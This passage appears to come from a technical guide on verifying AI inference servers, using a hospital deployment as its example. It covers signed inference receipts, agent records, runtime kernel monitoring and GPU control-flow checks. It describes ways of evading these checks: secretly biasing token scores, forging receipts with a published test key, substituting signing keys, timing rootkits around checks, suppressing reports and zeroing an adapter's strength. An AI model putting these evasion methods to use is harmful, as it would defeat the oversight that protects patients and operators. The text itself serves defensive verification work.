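The answer also depends on how the software chooses each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. Sampling settings control how random that choice is. Chantasantitam and colleagues attest a single answer with hashes of the question, model, tokenizer and response, but don't list the sampling settings separately. Unless the measured software fixes those settings, the same evidence would fit configurations with very different amounts of randomness. Other requests on the server can also affect the answer, and the accountable-disclosure system turns on a vLLM option that stops requests in the same batch from changing each other's numerical results.

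Software can also change a model's output without changing its weights, by adding to the scores before it picks a token. Suppose the model is choosing which drug to name and gives drug A a probability of 60%, drug B 30% and drug C 10%. A rule adds 1.39 to drug B's score, which quadruples its relative probability. The three values are now 60, 120 and 10, so drug B's probability is 120/190, or 63%, and it replaces drug A as the most likely recommendation.

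*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that adjusting a model's token scores can produce any set of target probabilities, as long as the original model considers every wanted token possible. If the model gives a token probability P and someone wants probability Q, adding log(Q/P) to the token's score produces exactly Q. An outsider who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from a rule applied afterwards. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal values during the calculation, also leaves no trace in the prompt. Camargo argues that a provider could secretly steer its models for political or commercial purposes, but doesn't show that any major provider does.

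Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. If somebody replaces a hospital's dosage guide with an old edition, the model will repeat the old doses. Spina and colleagues propose a signed list of approved document sources, with hashes of the collections, and monitoring that flags connections to any other source.

### Committing to the inference policy

Camargo proposes that the server also attest its inference policy, the rules that shape an answer while the model runs. The signed statement would be:

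R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is a hash, θ the weights, I the inference policy, S the sampling configuration, C the software that serves the model, and t the time. The time matters because an owner could change the policy without changing the weights or the model's name. The proposal also includes a signed log of policy changes.

The paper's later sketch of a deployment manifest adds hashes of the system prompt, the retrieval setup and any activation steering, but omits the serving software and the time. The hospital would need the items from both lists.

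Publishing hashes instead of the settings lets the owner keep a valuable system prompt private, while an auditor who has read the prompt can still check later that the server is using the same one. Hashing alone doesn't hide short settings such as the sampling configuration, because there are few enough plausible values that anyone could hash them all and look for a match. To keep these private, the owner would need to add a secret random value before hashing.

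A policy hash needs the same chain of checks as the weights. It is of little use unless the measured software reads its settings only from the hashed file. If an administrator changes the sampling settings with a command after startup, the report will contain the hash of a file the server no longer follows.

Retrieved documents are harder to check by hash because they are supposed to change. If the hospital updates its drug list every week, the hash of the collection changes too, and someone has to approve the new value each time. The hospital could instead accept any collection that its pharmacy has signed, but then an old edition would pass unless the policy also required a recent version.

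### The right files at the wrong setting

Suppose that the owner supplies the medical model in two parts, a public 70-billion-parameter base model and a private adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specializes a larger model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common method that Li and colleagues use, each adapted layer calculates:

output = W₀h + λB(Ah)

Here h is the layer's input, W₀ is the base model's original matrix, and A and B are two much smaller matrices that hold the specialized training. λ scales the adapter's effect. If λ is zero, the second term vanishes and the hospital gets the general model, even though the loader has checked both sets of weights and every hash is correct.

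Li and colleagues tested this with an adapter that extracts booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. Its normal λ was 2. When they loaded the genuine adapter with λ set to zero, all 144 outputs matched those of the base model and differed from those of the working adapter. Losing the adapter's effect would matter in practice because, on a GPU, the model got every detail right in 62% of 400 conversations with the adapter but only 14.25% without it, even with three worked examples in the prompt.

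The switch that set λ to zero existed only in the researchers' test images. Their normal service has no command for it, so a report that matches the normal image rules out the change. The hospital should therefore ask where its own server gets λ. If the value comes from a file that nobody measures, the evidence will be the same whether λ is 2 or zero. The hospital might notice the change by repeating some of the doctors' test questions, but it could not tell from the answers alone whether the adapter, the prompt or the sampling settings were responsible, for the reason Camargo gives.

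## What is in an attestation envelope, and how is it checked?

Once the hospital's server has its measurements and hashes, it sends them in an attestation envelope, a signed set of labelled values that someone else's software can read and check. The envelope's contents can be any of three things.

| Contents | Who signs | What the hospital learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a machine | The hardware | The values in the machine's registers | A TDX quote |
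| An attestation result | A verifier | Whether the verifier accepted those values | An EAT Attestation Result |
| A statement about one inference | The inference software | Which model, question and answer the software recorded | An Attested Inference Receipt |

A statement signed by inference software is easy to mistake for a hardware report. The software can write the approved register values into a statement about one answer, and the signature will be valid even if the hardware never reported those values.

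### Containers, claims and verdicts

COSE (CBOR Object Signing and Encryption) is a standard that defines signed containers. CBOR is a compact binary format similar to JSON, the text format many web services use. The simplest signed container, COSE_Sign1, has a header that the signature covers, a header that it doesn't cover, a payload and one signature. COSE specifies how to sign the payload but doesn't define what the payload means.

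The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025, defines claims that an attestation envelope can carry. Claims are labelled values, such as a nonce or a time of issue. A designer writes a profile that lists the claims a particular use requires. EAT nonces must be 8 to 64 bytes long and have at least 64 bits of randomness, so an attacker would have to guess among at least 18 billion billion values.

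*EAT Attestation Results*, an IETF working-group draft, also defines a format for the verifier's verdict, called EAR. With EAR, the hospital's client software can act on a verdict without having to interpret evidence from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but the hospital has to trust the verifier and the policy it applied.

Software builders often use a different pair of formats. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and records a claim about it, such as which build system produced it. In the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), the signature covers both the statement and a label for its type, so that nobody can present it as another kind of document. The download page for AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a record format for AI agents, shows an in-toto statement that links the package's hash to the GitHub project that published it. The hospital can use a statement like this to check where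 its inference software came from, but not whether the server is running it.

### A receipt for one answer

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a receipt that refers to a specific question and answer, which a TDX quote does not. The inference software signs a receipt after each request, using COSE_Sign1 as the container and an EAT profile for the claims. Version 02, from July 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and it expires on January 6, 2027.

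The draft's sample receipt describes a small text model in an AWS Nitro enclave. It contains the 16 required claims:

| Claim | Sample value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | cyntrisec.com | The issuer |
| `iat` | 1740000000 | When the inference finished, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `cti` | 16 bytes | A unique ID for the receipt |
| `eat_profile` | A fixed web address | The rules the receipt follows |
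| `model_id`, `model_version` | minilm-l6-v2, 1.0.0 | Names that the operator chose |
| `model_hash` | 32 bytes | The model's files |
| `request_hash`, `response_hash` | 32 bytes each | The question and the answer |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | 32 bytes | The full hardware report, which the receipt doesn't include |
| `enclave_measurements` | Three 48-byte values | The enclave's image, its kernel and startup files, and its application |
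| `policy_version` | policy-2026.02 | The policy that governs the software |
| `sequence_number` | 1 | The receipt's place in the current session |
| `execution_time_ms`, `memory_peak_mb` | 77, 0 | Running time and peak memory |
| `security_mode` | production | Whether this is a production or a test system |

A receipt can also include a nonce. The hospital's client would send a fresh one with each question and look for it in the receipt. The nonce has to come from the hospital, because a server that chose its own could have prepared the receipt in advance.

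The other optional claim records how the software calculated the model hash. The software may have hashed one weight file, several weight files joined in filename order, or a manifest that lists the hash of each file. Only the manifest can include the tokenizer and configuration. If the receipt omits this claim, the hospital can still compare the model hash with a known one, but can't be sure how to recalculate it from the files.

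The request hash covers the question as the software defines it, which may differ from what the model processed. For example, the software might hash the hospital's text and then add a system prompt. The receipt has no separate field for system prompts or sampling settings, though Tsyrulnikov suggests adding both in a later version. With those fields, the hospital could reject a receipt that lists the wrong sampling temperature. But it generally couldn't confirm the setting by rerunning the question, because GPU inference isn't bit-for-bit reproducible.

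Quantization at load time also leaves the model hash unchanged. Another individual IETF draft would add a signed record that links a quantized model to the original and limits the error in each layer.

### Four layers of checks

The draft puts its checks in four layers, and a receipt that fails one goes no further.

Layer 1 checks only the container. The receipt must be signed with Ed25519, so an attacker can't substitute a weaker algorithm. It can't exceed 65,536 bytes, although a typical receipt is under a kilobyte. The header that the signature doesn't cover must be empty, because anyone who handled the receipt could add to it without invalidating the signature.

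Layer 2 checks the signature before the software reads any claim. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on an elliptic curve and a number S, and the verifier tests whether:

[S]B = R + [k]A

Here A is the signer's public key, B is a fixed point on the curve, and [S]B means B added to itself S times. The number k is SHA-512(R ‖ A ‖ M), where M is the signed message. Adding B to itself L times, for a particular large number L, gives the curve's zero point. So if S satisfies the equation, S + L does too, and anyone could turn one valid signature into another without the private key. The draft prevents this by rejecting any S that isn't smaller than L.

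Layer 3 decodes the claims. All 16 must be present and have the right length and type, the model hash can't be all zeros, and the receipt can't contain any claim that the profile doesn't define.

Layer 4 applies the hospital's own policy. The client can require its own nonce, a particular model hash or a particular type of hardware, and it can reject a receipt ID it has seen before. It can also limit the receipt's age:

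now − maximum age ≤ `iat` ≤ now + allowance for clock differences

With a maximum age of five minutes, the sample would pass if it arrived 120 seconds after the inference, but not if someone replayed it the next day. Since the sample has no nonce, the client would need to store receipt IDs to catch a replay within those five minutes.

The draft comes with 19 test receipts, 17 of them deliberately faulty. The sample is one of the two valid ones and passes all four layers. It would pass even if no enclave had existed, because Tsyrulnikov publishes the secret value behind the test signatures, which is the byte 2a repeated 32 times. Anyone can use it to sign a receipt that attributes any answer to any model, and the signature will be valid under the sample's public key.

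Passing the four layers therefore shows that a receipt is well formed, signed by the holder of a certain key, and consistent with the hospital's policy. Tsyrulnikov calls these checks AIR-local verification and forbids presenting them as proof that the answer came from a TEE.

### Which claims can the hospital confirm?

The signature shows only that the software made a claim. Tsyrulnikov sorts the 16 required and two optional claims into three trust classes according to what else could confirm them.

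| Trust class | Claims | How the hospital can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-asserted | Issuer, time, receipt ID, profile, model name and version, hashing method, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode | It has no independent evidence |
| Externally corroborable | Nonce, model hash, request hash, response hash | Compare them with values or files it already has |
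| Attestation-corroborable | Hash of the hardware report, platform measurements | Obtain and validate the hardware report, then compare |

The sample shows why self-asserted claims are weak evidence. It lists a peak memory of 0 megabytes, which is impossible for a running model, and a timestamp of February 19, 2025, although the policy's name suggests February 2026. These are only test values, but no layer rejects them unless the verifier sets an age limit.

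The server also reports its own security mode, so a dishonest server can falsely write "production". The claim is useful only when an honest test server writes "evaluation" so that production verifiers reject its receipts. Tsyrulnikov recalls that earlier versions of EAT let a device state its own security level. The working group removed that claim before publication because a device's own statement doesn't prove its security level.

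A claim can mislead even when outside evidence can corroborate it. Software could be written to copy the hash of version 3 into its receipts while running a cheaper model, so a match is meaningful only if the hospital has also checked the software that calculates the hash. Similarly, matching request and response hashes identify two texts but don't show that the model produced the second from the first.

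Short answers, like short settings, are easy to guess from their hashes, so a receipt for a yes-or-no question about a patient can reveal the answer. Including a secret random value in the hash prevents this in both cases, but an auditor would then need that value as well as the answer.

### Matching the receipt to the hardware report

The inference software writes the platform measurements into the receipt and signs them with its own key. They are 48-byte register values, so they look like hardware evidence, but a program on an ordinary computer could copy the same values from a published list of reference values. Until the hospital compares them with the hardware's own report, they are self-asserted, like the 0 megabytes.

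To make that comparison, the hospital's software first obtains the report and checks that its signature traces back to the chip maker or, for Nitro, to AWS. It hashes the report and compares the result with `attestation_doc_hash`. Then it checks that every register value in the receipt matches the one in the report. It also has to appraise the report as it would any other evidence, because a receipt from a machine in debug mode can still match that machine's report.

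The inference software chooses which optional registers to include, so it could omit one that would reveal a problem. For TDX, the draft requires only the launch measurement and the first two run-time registers. On Google Cloud, this makes the kernel's register and the customer-defined register optional, so a receipt could pass without identifying the kernel or the inference software. The hospital's policy should list every register it needs and reject any receipt that lacks any of them.

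The hospital must also check whose key signed the receipt. Otherwise, the operator could start one genuine server with the approved image and save its report. On an ordinary computer, the operator could then create a new key pair, run a cheaper model and sign receipts that contain the saved report's hash and register values. The report would be genuine, the registers would match and the signatures would be valid, even though the approved server did not produce the answers.

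The operator in that example substitutes a key, while Tsyrulnikov describes an attacker who substitutes a report. The attacker breaks into the inference software, copies its signing key and pairs the key with a report from another image or machine. A verifier that checks only the receipt's signature and the report's hash would accept the combination.

Key binding prevents both substitutions by putting the receipt-signing key inside the hardware report. On Nitro, the software generates the key pair in the enclave and places the public key in a field called `user_data`, which the report's signature covers. A TDX quote has a 64-byte field for data like this, and the draft gives a way to fill it:

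REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ signing key ‖ nonce ‖ extra evidence)

The label shows what the hash is for, and the connection key belongs to the encrypted connection. The last item is either a marker for "none" or the hash of further platform evidence. The draft puts a length before most of the items, because otherwise "ab" followed by "c" would produce the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc". The verifier recalculates the hash with the key that signed the receipt and rejects the quote if the result differs.

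Key binding doesn't stop a thief who uses the stolen key with its original report, since the two match. The hospital still relies on the TEE and the software inside it to keep the key secret. The draft also bans any other use of the key, so that nobody can present a signature from another protocol as a receipt.

### The GPUs, the startup report and the missing receipts

An AIR receipt covers only the CPU's TEE, so the hospital would have to check its eight GPUs separately. When Tsyrulnikov's team tested the format on a Google Cloud machine with an H100 in February 2026, the receipt contained only the TDX measurements. The draft forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential computing mode.

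The hardware report behind the receipt is usually generated at startup. It can show that the key belongs to software the hardware measured then, but not that the machine was in the same state when it answered a question weeks later.

The team's own software performs the full check only on Nitro. On TDX, its receipts refer to a startup quote, while a separate report contains the key binding. Version 02 doesn't allow this split for proof of a TEE, so if the hospital's server used TDX, the hospital could treat these receipts as a signed log of what the software recorded, but not as proof that a TEE produced the answers.

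The receipts may also be incomplete. If the hospital has receipts 1 to 460 and 462, it may be missing one. But if the server answered 500 questions and the operator deleted the last 40 receipts, the remaining numbers would have no gap. The count also restarts whenever the software does, and compromised software can write any number.

An auditor who checks the receipt a year later also can't be sure when the answer was produced. The hospital knows that it created a nonce moments before the answer came back, but the auditor didn't see this happen. The receipt's only timestamp comes from the server's clock, and on Nitro the enclave uses the host's clock, which the operator could set.

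### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log gives the auditor a record that doesn't depend on the server's clock. It is a list to which its operator can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection. The IETF published an architecture for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as RFC 9943 in June 2026.

The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With eight receipts, the log hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that receipt 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: that of receipt 4, the combined hash of receipts 1 and 2, and the combined hash of receipts 5 to 8. The auditor uses them to recalculate the root and compares it with the one the log signed. With two billion entries, the proof needs only 31 hashes, or 992 bytes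 at 32 bytes each.

Changing or deleting an old receipt would change the root, and anyone who had kept the earlier root could show that the log's history no longer matches it. The auditor also learns when the log accepted the receipt and in what order relative to other receipts. The acceptance time shows that the receipt existed by that point, but not when the inference took place.

A log can't reveal receipts that nobody submitted. Tsyrulnikov suggests several remedies, including requiring every receipt to be logged and having client software enforce that rule. The hospital's client could refuse to display an answer until it received proof that the log contained the receipt. If an operator hid the receipt, no doctor would see the answer.

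A separate individual draft at the IETF requires the log's operator to be independent of the company that runs the AI agent. Otherwise, one company could decide both which records to submit and which version of the log to show each visitor. That draft also uses the abbreviation AIR, but for its own type of record. Tsyrulnikov's version 02 leaves the connection to a log for later, so the hospital's supplier would have to design the outer envelope that SCITT requires.

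### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a record format for AI agents, which are programs that let a model use tools such as databases and email. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, introduced it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on August 25 that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to it. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop the format.

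| | AIR, version 02 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| What one record covers | One inference | One session by default, or one tool call |
| What happened | Hashes of the question and answer | The number of tool calls and a hash of their record |
| Policy | A version name | A version, a hash and an enforcement mode |
| Verifier's verdict | Not included | Included |
| Transparency log | Left to a separate envelope | A field for the log entry's address |

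AgenTrust's sample TRACE record mixes kinds of content that the hospital should keep apart: a hardware measurement, statements about the session, and a verdict of "affirming" with the verifier's web address. The sample has no separate signature from the verifier, so the hospital should ask the verifier for its own signed result. Otherwise, an agent could report that it had passed.

The sample also names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and includes a hash of its weights. Anthropic doesn't release those weights, so an outside auditor could confirm the hash only if Anthropic supplied a reference value. This problem affects any closed model, whatever the record's format.

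The hospital has to check the enforcement mode as well as the policy hash. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the reference implementation, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. In advisory mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it through, so a record can contain the correct policy hash even though the agent broke the policy. The gateway can also run as ordinary software, in which case it signs its records without a hardware report to support them.

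Siddique (2026), who leads TRACE, writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the records cover only what happens at the gateway: which tools the agent called, which policy was loaded and what the policy decided for each call. If an agent at the hospital looked up a dose, the record could show that the policy allowed the query, but not that the database returned the right dose. As of July 2026, the team was still working on logging the records publicly and had not yet added support for confidential GPUs, although the format already listed the H100. Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the project's documentation also excludes protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

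### How settled are these formats?

EAT, COSE and the SCITT architecture are published RFCs. EAR is still a draft, but an IETF working group is developing it. AIR is an individual draft with no working group behind it. The only two implementations that Tsyrulnikov lists come from the same team, so their agreement is weak evidence that an unrelated company would interpret the draft in the same way. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, lists several competing proposals for signed receipts that address similar problems.

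TRACE has bigger sponsors, but it is also unfinished. Its reference implementation is a developer preview, and future changes may break existing software. OPAQUE (2026) reported 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks. That count can include automated downloads and doesn't measure how many organizations rely on the records. OPAQUE also announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine removed this detail from its article *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) after learning that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had deleted it from their statements.

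If the hospital requires one of these formats in a contract, it should specify the exact version. It should also keep the original processor and GPU reports, because a receipt contains only a hash of the processor's report, and nobody can recover the report from its hash.

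## Does a report stay true while the system runs?

Suppose the hospital's server passes every check at 9:00 and starts answering questions. At 9:01, an attacker sends a request that exploits a bug in the inference software, gains administrator rights and installs a rootkit, malicious code that hides in the operating system's kernel. The rootkit copies patient records as they arrive. The 9:00 report still correctly describes how the server started, but it doesn't describe the server's current state. The hospital could go on trusting the server until someone restarts it, which might not happen for a month.

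The TEE doesn't prevent this, because Linux inside a TDX or SEV machine is just as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits as Linux anywhere else (Thomas, Schmalz et al., 2026, *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*). Isolation can even help the attacker. The hardware that keeps the cloud operator out also stops the owner from inspecting the machine from outside, so a rootkit can steal model weights unobserved (Qu, Feng et al., 2026, *RealmEye*).

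A system can change after it is measured, and security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) starts from the fact that measurement can at best detect corruption, not prevent it. A shorter gap still helps, because an attacker who wants to escape detection has to act within it.

### A new signature on old measurements

The hospital could request a new TDX quote every minute, each with a fresh nonce to rule out a replay. But the launch measurement never changes after startup, and the run-time registers change only when software extends them. In the earlier toy example, the register held 79 after startup. It would still hold 79 an hour after the attack, so the new quote would contain a measurement more than an hour old, even though its signature was only a few seconds old.

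Such a quote would reveal a restart into different software, but not a change to software that is already running. Detecting such a change requires examining the machine's memory and activity again.

### What the runtime layer checks

Spina and colleagues' draft framework mainly addresses this problem. It sorts evidence into three layers. The platform and image layers cover the hardware and the approved software, mostly at startup. The runtime layer collects new evidence while the server runs, every 60 seconds by default.

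Part of that evidence concerns the kernel. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel looks up the address of the right routine in its system call table. A rootkit can replace that address so that every request to open a file runs the attacker's code. A similar table lists the routines the processor runs when a device sends a signal or an error occurs. The monitor hashes both tables and compares the hashes with those taken at startup. The rest of the evidence concerns programs and what they do.

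| Evidence | What the monitor compares it with | What it could catch on the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|
| System call and interrupt tables | Their hashes at startup | A rootkit that intercepts file reads |
| Loaded kernel modules | A list of permitted modules | An unapproved driver |
| New entries in the IMA log | Hashes of approved files | A program that someone copied onto the server |
| Newly started processes | A list of permitted processes | The inference server opening a command line |
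| Outgoing connections | A list of permitted destinations | Patient records going to an unknown address |
| Each process's system calls | A profile of normal use | The inference server suddenly reading many files |

A more thorough kernel check looks for inconsistencies in the kernel's internal records. For example, a rootkit can hide a process by removing it from the kernel's process list, without touching either table. Thomas and colleagues use a tool called the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) for this check. An attacker may get in through an unforeseen bug, but there are relatively few places in the kernel they can change to stay there, and LKIM checks most of them. In their test system, which filtered email between two networks, attestation slowed the work by about 1.3%. An inference server has a different workload, so the slowdown could differ.

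Process and network evidence can produce an alert instead of a failure. Operators need this option at first because they must learn what their software normally does before they can treat a departure from it as an attack.

### An appraiser inside the machine

In the arrangement described so far, a remote verifier compares the measurements with reference values. Spina and colleagues instead put the appraiser, the program that makes this comparison, inside the TEE or next to it. Another program, the publisher, sends out only the signed verdicts.

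Exporting the raw evidence would raise privacy concerns, since it includes process lists and the layout of kernel memory. It could also involve a lot of data. A kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, and exporting even one gigabyte every 60 seconds would add up to 1.44 terabytes a day. The TEE also protects the appraiser from the cloud operator.

But the hospital now receives a "pass" from inside the machine it is worried about, and can't repeat the comparison itself. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority". They recommend measuring the appraiser's policy file, including the reference values and thresholds. This measurement shows which rules the appraiser loaded, but not whether a rootkit has altered the appraiser since.

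The risk depends on where the appraiser runs. AMD's confidential virtual machines have several privilege levels, and software at the highest level can inspect a kernel at a lower one without relying on that kernel. According to Qu and colleagues, an earlier system called 00SEVen inspects AMD machines this way, but Arm's equivalent technology has no such levels. They built RealmEye to inspect Arm machines by other means.

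An appraiser that runs as an ordinary program depends on the kernel it is checking. Thomas and colleagues accept this weakness in LKIM, which currently gets information from the running kernel, so a rootkit designed to target LKIM could supply false data. Older versions avoided this by running in a separate virtual machine and reading the kernel's memory through the hypervisor. The hospital can't copy that arrangement directly, because its hypervisor can't read the protected memory.

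### Sixty seconds, and two missed reports

An attacker who controls the publisher may be unable to forge signed verdicts but can easily stop sending them. In MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), the working group concedes that no cryptography can force a compromised publisher to announce a breach. The framework therefore treats it as a failure when no verdict arrives within a set time. The recommended limit is twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds at the default setting.

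Suppose the hospital's server answers two requests per second. If an attacker takes it over just after a check, the server answers 120 requests before the next check 60 seconds later. If the attacker also blocks the reports, the hospital stops trusting the server after 120 seconds, by which time it has answered 240 requests.

| How the hospital finds out | Longest exposure | Requests at 2 per second |
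|---|---|---|
| The next runtime check fails | 60 seconds | 120 |
| Reports stop after a pass | 120 seconds | 240 |
| The server restarts after 30 days, with no runtime checks | 30 days | 5,184,000 |

An attack at a random moment would expose 60 requests on average if the next check caught it, or 180 if the reports stopped. These figures assume that the check detects the attack, and exclude the time needed to run the check and cut off the server.

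Weights are harder to protect this way than patient records. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy all 140 gigabytes in 112 seconds, which is just under the silence limit. The model's owner might therefore also want to cap outgoing traffic. With a cap of one gigabit per second, the copy would take almost 19 minutes.

A shorter interval reduces the exposure but causes more false alarms. With a check every 10 seconds, the attacker would get at most 40 requests, but a 20-second network fault would count as a failure. Spina and colleagues leave the interval to each deployment and require the server to disclose it. They also recommend checks on demand, so the hospital could request one just before it sends a large batch of records.

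The attacker can't cover a gap in reporting by replaying old passing reports, because every report includes a counter that must be higher than the last. Restarting the server resets the counter, but it also ends the session, and the server has to repeat attestation from the beginning.

None of this rereads the weights, which the loader checked only once. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for models on users' own devices that rechecks a few of the model's layers in memory after every set number of generated tokens. Checking only some layers saves time, but a check can miss an altered layer. Suppose an attacker alters one layer of an 80-layer model and each check covers four layers picked at random. A single check would miss the change 95% of the time, and 45 checks in a row would all miss it about 10% of the time.

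### A rootkit that leaves before the check

An attacker can also remove malicious changes before the next check. Suppose the server passes attestation at 9:00:00, the attacker installs a rootkit at 9:00:10 and removes it at 9:00:50, and the server passes again at 9:01:00. Both results are correct, but the attacker has read the records from 80 requests.

The rootkit may leave a trace, depending on how it got in. If the attacker loaded it as a kernel module, IMA logged the file before it loaded. Removing the module doesn't remove that entry, and an edited log would no longer match the register. The appraiser would find an unknown file in the log at 9:01:00 even though the list of loaded modules looked normal. This check requires a register that the kernel can extend but not reset, such as TDX's run-time registers.

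If the attacker instead uses a bug to write directly into the kernel's memory, no file is loaded, so the log has no entry. Once a rootkit is running, it can also switch IMA off.

The order of the checks also matters. If the server checks its processes before its kernel, a rootkit installed weeks earlier can hide a malicious process from the first check and then restore the kernel before the second. If the server checks the kernel first, the attacker has to restore the kernel for that check and then corrupt it again in the moments before the process check.

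Rowe proves a general version of this, the "recent or deep" theorem. If a system measures its deeper components before the ones that depend on them, an attacker can escape detection only by corrupting something very recently or by corrupting something deeper still. The theorem doesn't rule out either attack, and some attackers may be fast enough for the first. Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who can both corrupt the kernel within moments and time the corruption to the attestation schedule.

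During those 40 seconds, the rootkit could copy the key that signs the server's inference receipts, and the attacker could keep signing false receipts after every check had returned to normal. Thomas and colleagues therefore keep their attestation key in a trusted platform module, which uses the key only if the machine started with the approved software. But their software needs a password-like secret to request a signature, and a rootkit might find that secret in memory.

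### What the checks can miss

Linux has debugging features, such as kprobes and ftrace, that let an administrator attach extra code to many kernel functions. An attacker can use them to run malicious code while leaving both tables and the module list unchanged. Spina and colleagues want monitors to list all such active hooks or disclose that they don't.

IMA can miss Python scripts while the system runs, just as it can at startup, so the draft also recommends watching the program's behavior. That might reveal a new script that connects to an unknown address, but probably not one that removes allergies from patient summaries.

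An attacker can also stay within the expected behavior. The hospital's server has to send text to the doctors' computers, so malicious code could hide one patient's details in the answer to a question about another. The monitor would record a permitted process using a permitted connection. Spina and colleagues also mention hiding data in the timing of messages or in the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. An optional check of those lookups could catch some cases.

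The framework doesn't cover attacks that change only data. MITRE gives the example of changing a value in memory that marks a user as an administrator. On the hospital's server, an equivalent attack would be changing λ, the adapter's strength setting, from 2 to zero in memory. This would switch off the adapter without the server loading a new file, starting a new process or opening a new connection.

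Nobody has yet shown how well the complete framework works. MITRE (2026) released the draft on July 16, and the working group plans an open-source version. The group states in the threat model that it hasn't done formal testing or validation against the threat catalogs it drew on, and leaves tests of the countermeasures to future work. Invary, one of the contributors, also has a product to sell, and in *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* it invites readers to see how its software implements the runtime layer.

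### Following the program's path on the GPU

The framework is of little use on the GPU, where most inference happens. Spina and colleagues note that evidence of GPU behavior, such as memory access patterns, depends on unstandardized data from the manufacturers. The GPU's own report covers its firmware and settings, but not the path each program takes while it runs.

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. Before the program runs, a tool maps its blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them. While the program runs, the tool records which blocks execute, and a verifier checks that every jump is on the map. This can expose an attacker who makes approved code run in the wrong order, which a file hash would not reveal.

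Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, present the first system that does this for a CPU and GPU together. Four of the six researchers work at NVIDIA alone, and a fifth works there as well as at a university. They consider five kinds of attack. (GPU programs are also called kernels, but here "kernel" means only the core of Linux.)

| Attack | Example | What the prototype does |
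|---|---|---|
| Hijack the CPU program | A memory bug sends the program to the wrong code | Records the path but doesn't check it |
| Hijack a GPU program | A similar bug on the GPU | Checks the path; detected a test attack |
| Alter a GPU program | Someone edits it before it reaches the GPU | Hashes it; no test attack |
| Substitute another approved GPU program | A robot runs the wrong vision model and reports no obstacle | Records the launch for a person to check; no test attack |
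| Change the launch settings | The GPU program runs with the wrong number of threads | Records the launch for a person to check; no test attack |

The system has to cover both chips because of the last two attacks. If an attacker replaces one approved program with another, the CPU and GPU each still follow a permitted path. WarpGuard is designed to catch this by linking every GPU launch to the CPU instruction that requested it, then looking up which GPU programs and settings that instruction may use.

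A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one would produce too much data. On NVIDIA's chips, threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard makes one record for the whole warp, which reduces the data by a factor of up to 32. If the threads split at a branch, the GPU runs each subgroup in turn and WarpGuard records each one.

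The test attack exploited a memory bug in a GPU function that adds 1 to a value. Lindenmeier and colleagues overwrote the function's return address so that the program jumped to another function, which adds 10. Both functions were on the map, so checking the blocks alone found nothing wrong, but checking the arrows caught the jump immediately. They had added an unused call to the second function so that their tool would include it, so the test may be somewhat easier than a real attack.

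The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, with eight image-processing models. Recording every block made the models 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, but left out detail within functions. One image classifier, ResNet-50, processed 82.1 images per second with function-level recording and 20.5 with block-level recording, compared with about 318 normally.

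Programs that launch many short GPU tasks slowed down much more. In a separate set of scientific benchmarks, inserting recording code alone added 63.7 seconds to a program that normally takes 0.56 seconds. Most of the overall slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert this code. Hardware tracing could bring the CPU's share below 5%, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

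If the function-level figures applied to the hospital's server, its throughput would fall from two requests per second to between 0.29 and 1.05. However, nobody has tested WarpGuard on a large language model, and it can't yet map the GPU programs that some AI software generates while running. The prototype also identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash not designed to resist forgery, so a production version would need a cryptographic hash.

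WarpGuard also relies on the operating system and GPU driver being uncompromised, so the rootkit from 9:01 could defeat it. An attacker who takes over a GPU program might erase WarpGuard's records, because they stay in GPU memory until the CPU collects them. WarpGuard would also miss a change to λ, because it tracks the instructions the GPU runs rather than the numbers they work on, and the GPU uses the same instructions to multiply by 0 as by 2.

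## How does a report lead to a decision to let a model run?

Before a signed report can affect whether a model runs, someone has to decide which reports are good enough, and a program has to apply that decision at a point where it can still refuse. The hospital's model passes three such points, or gates, between the owner's build system and the first patient record.

| Gate | What it checks | Who applies it | What a refusal does |
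|---|---|---|---|
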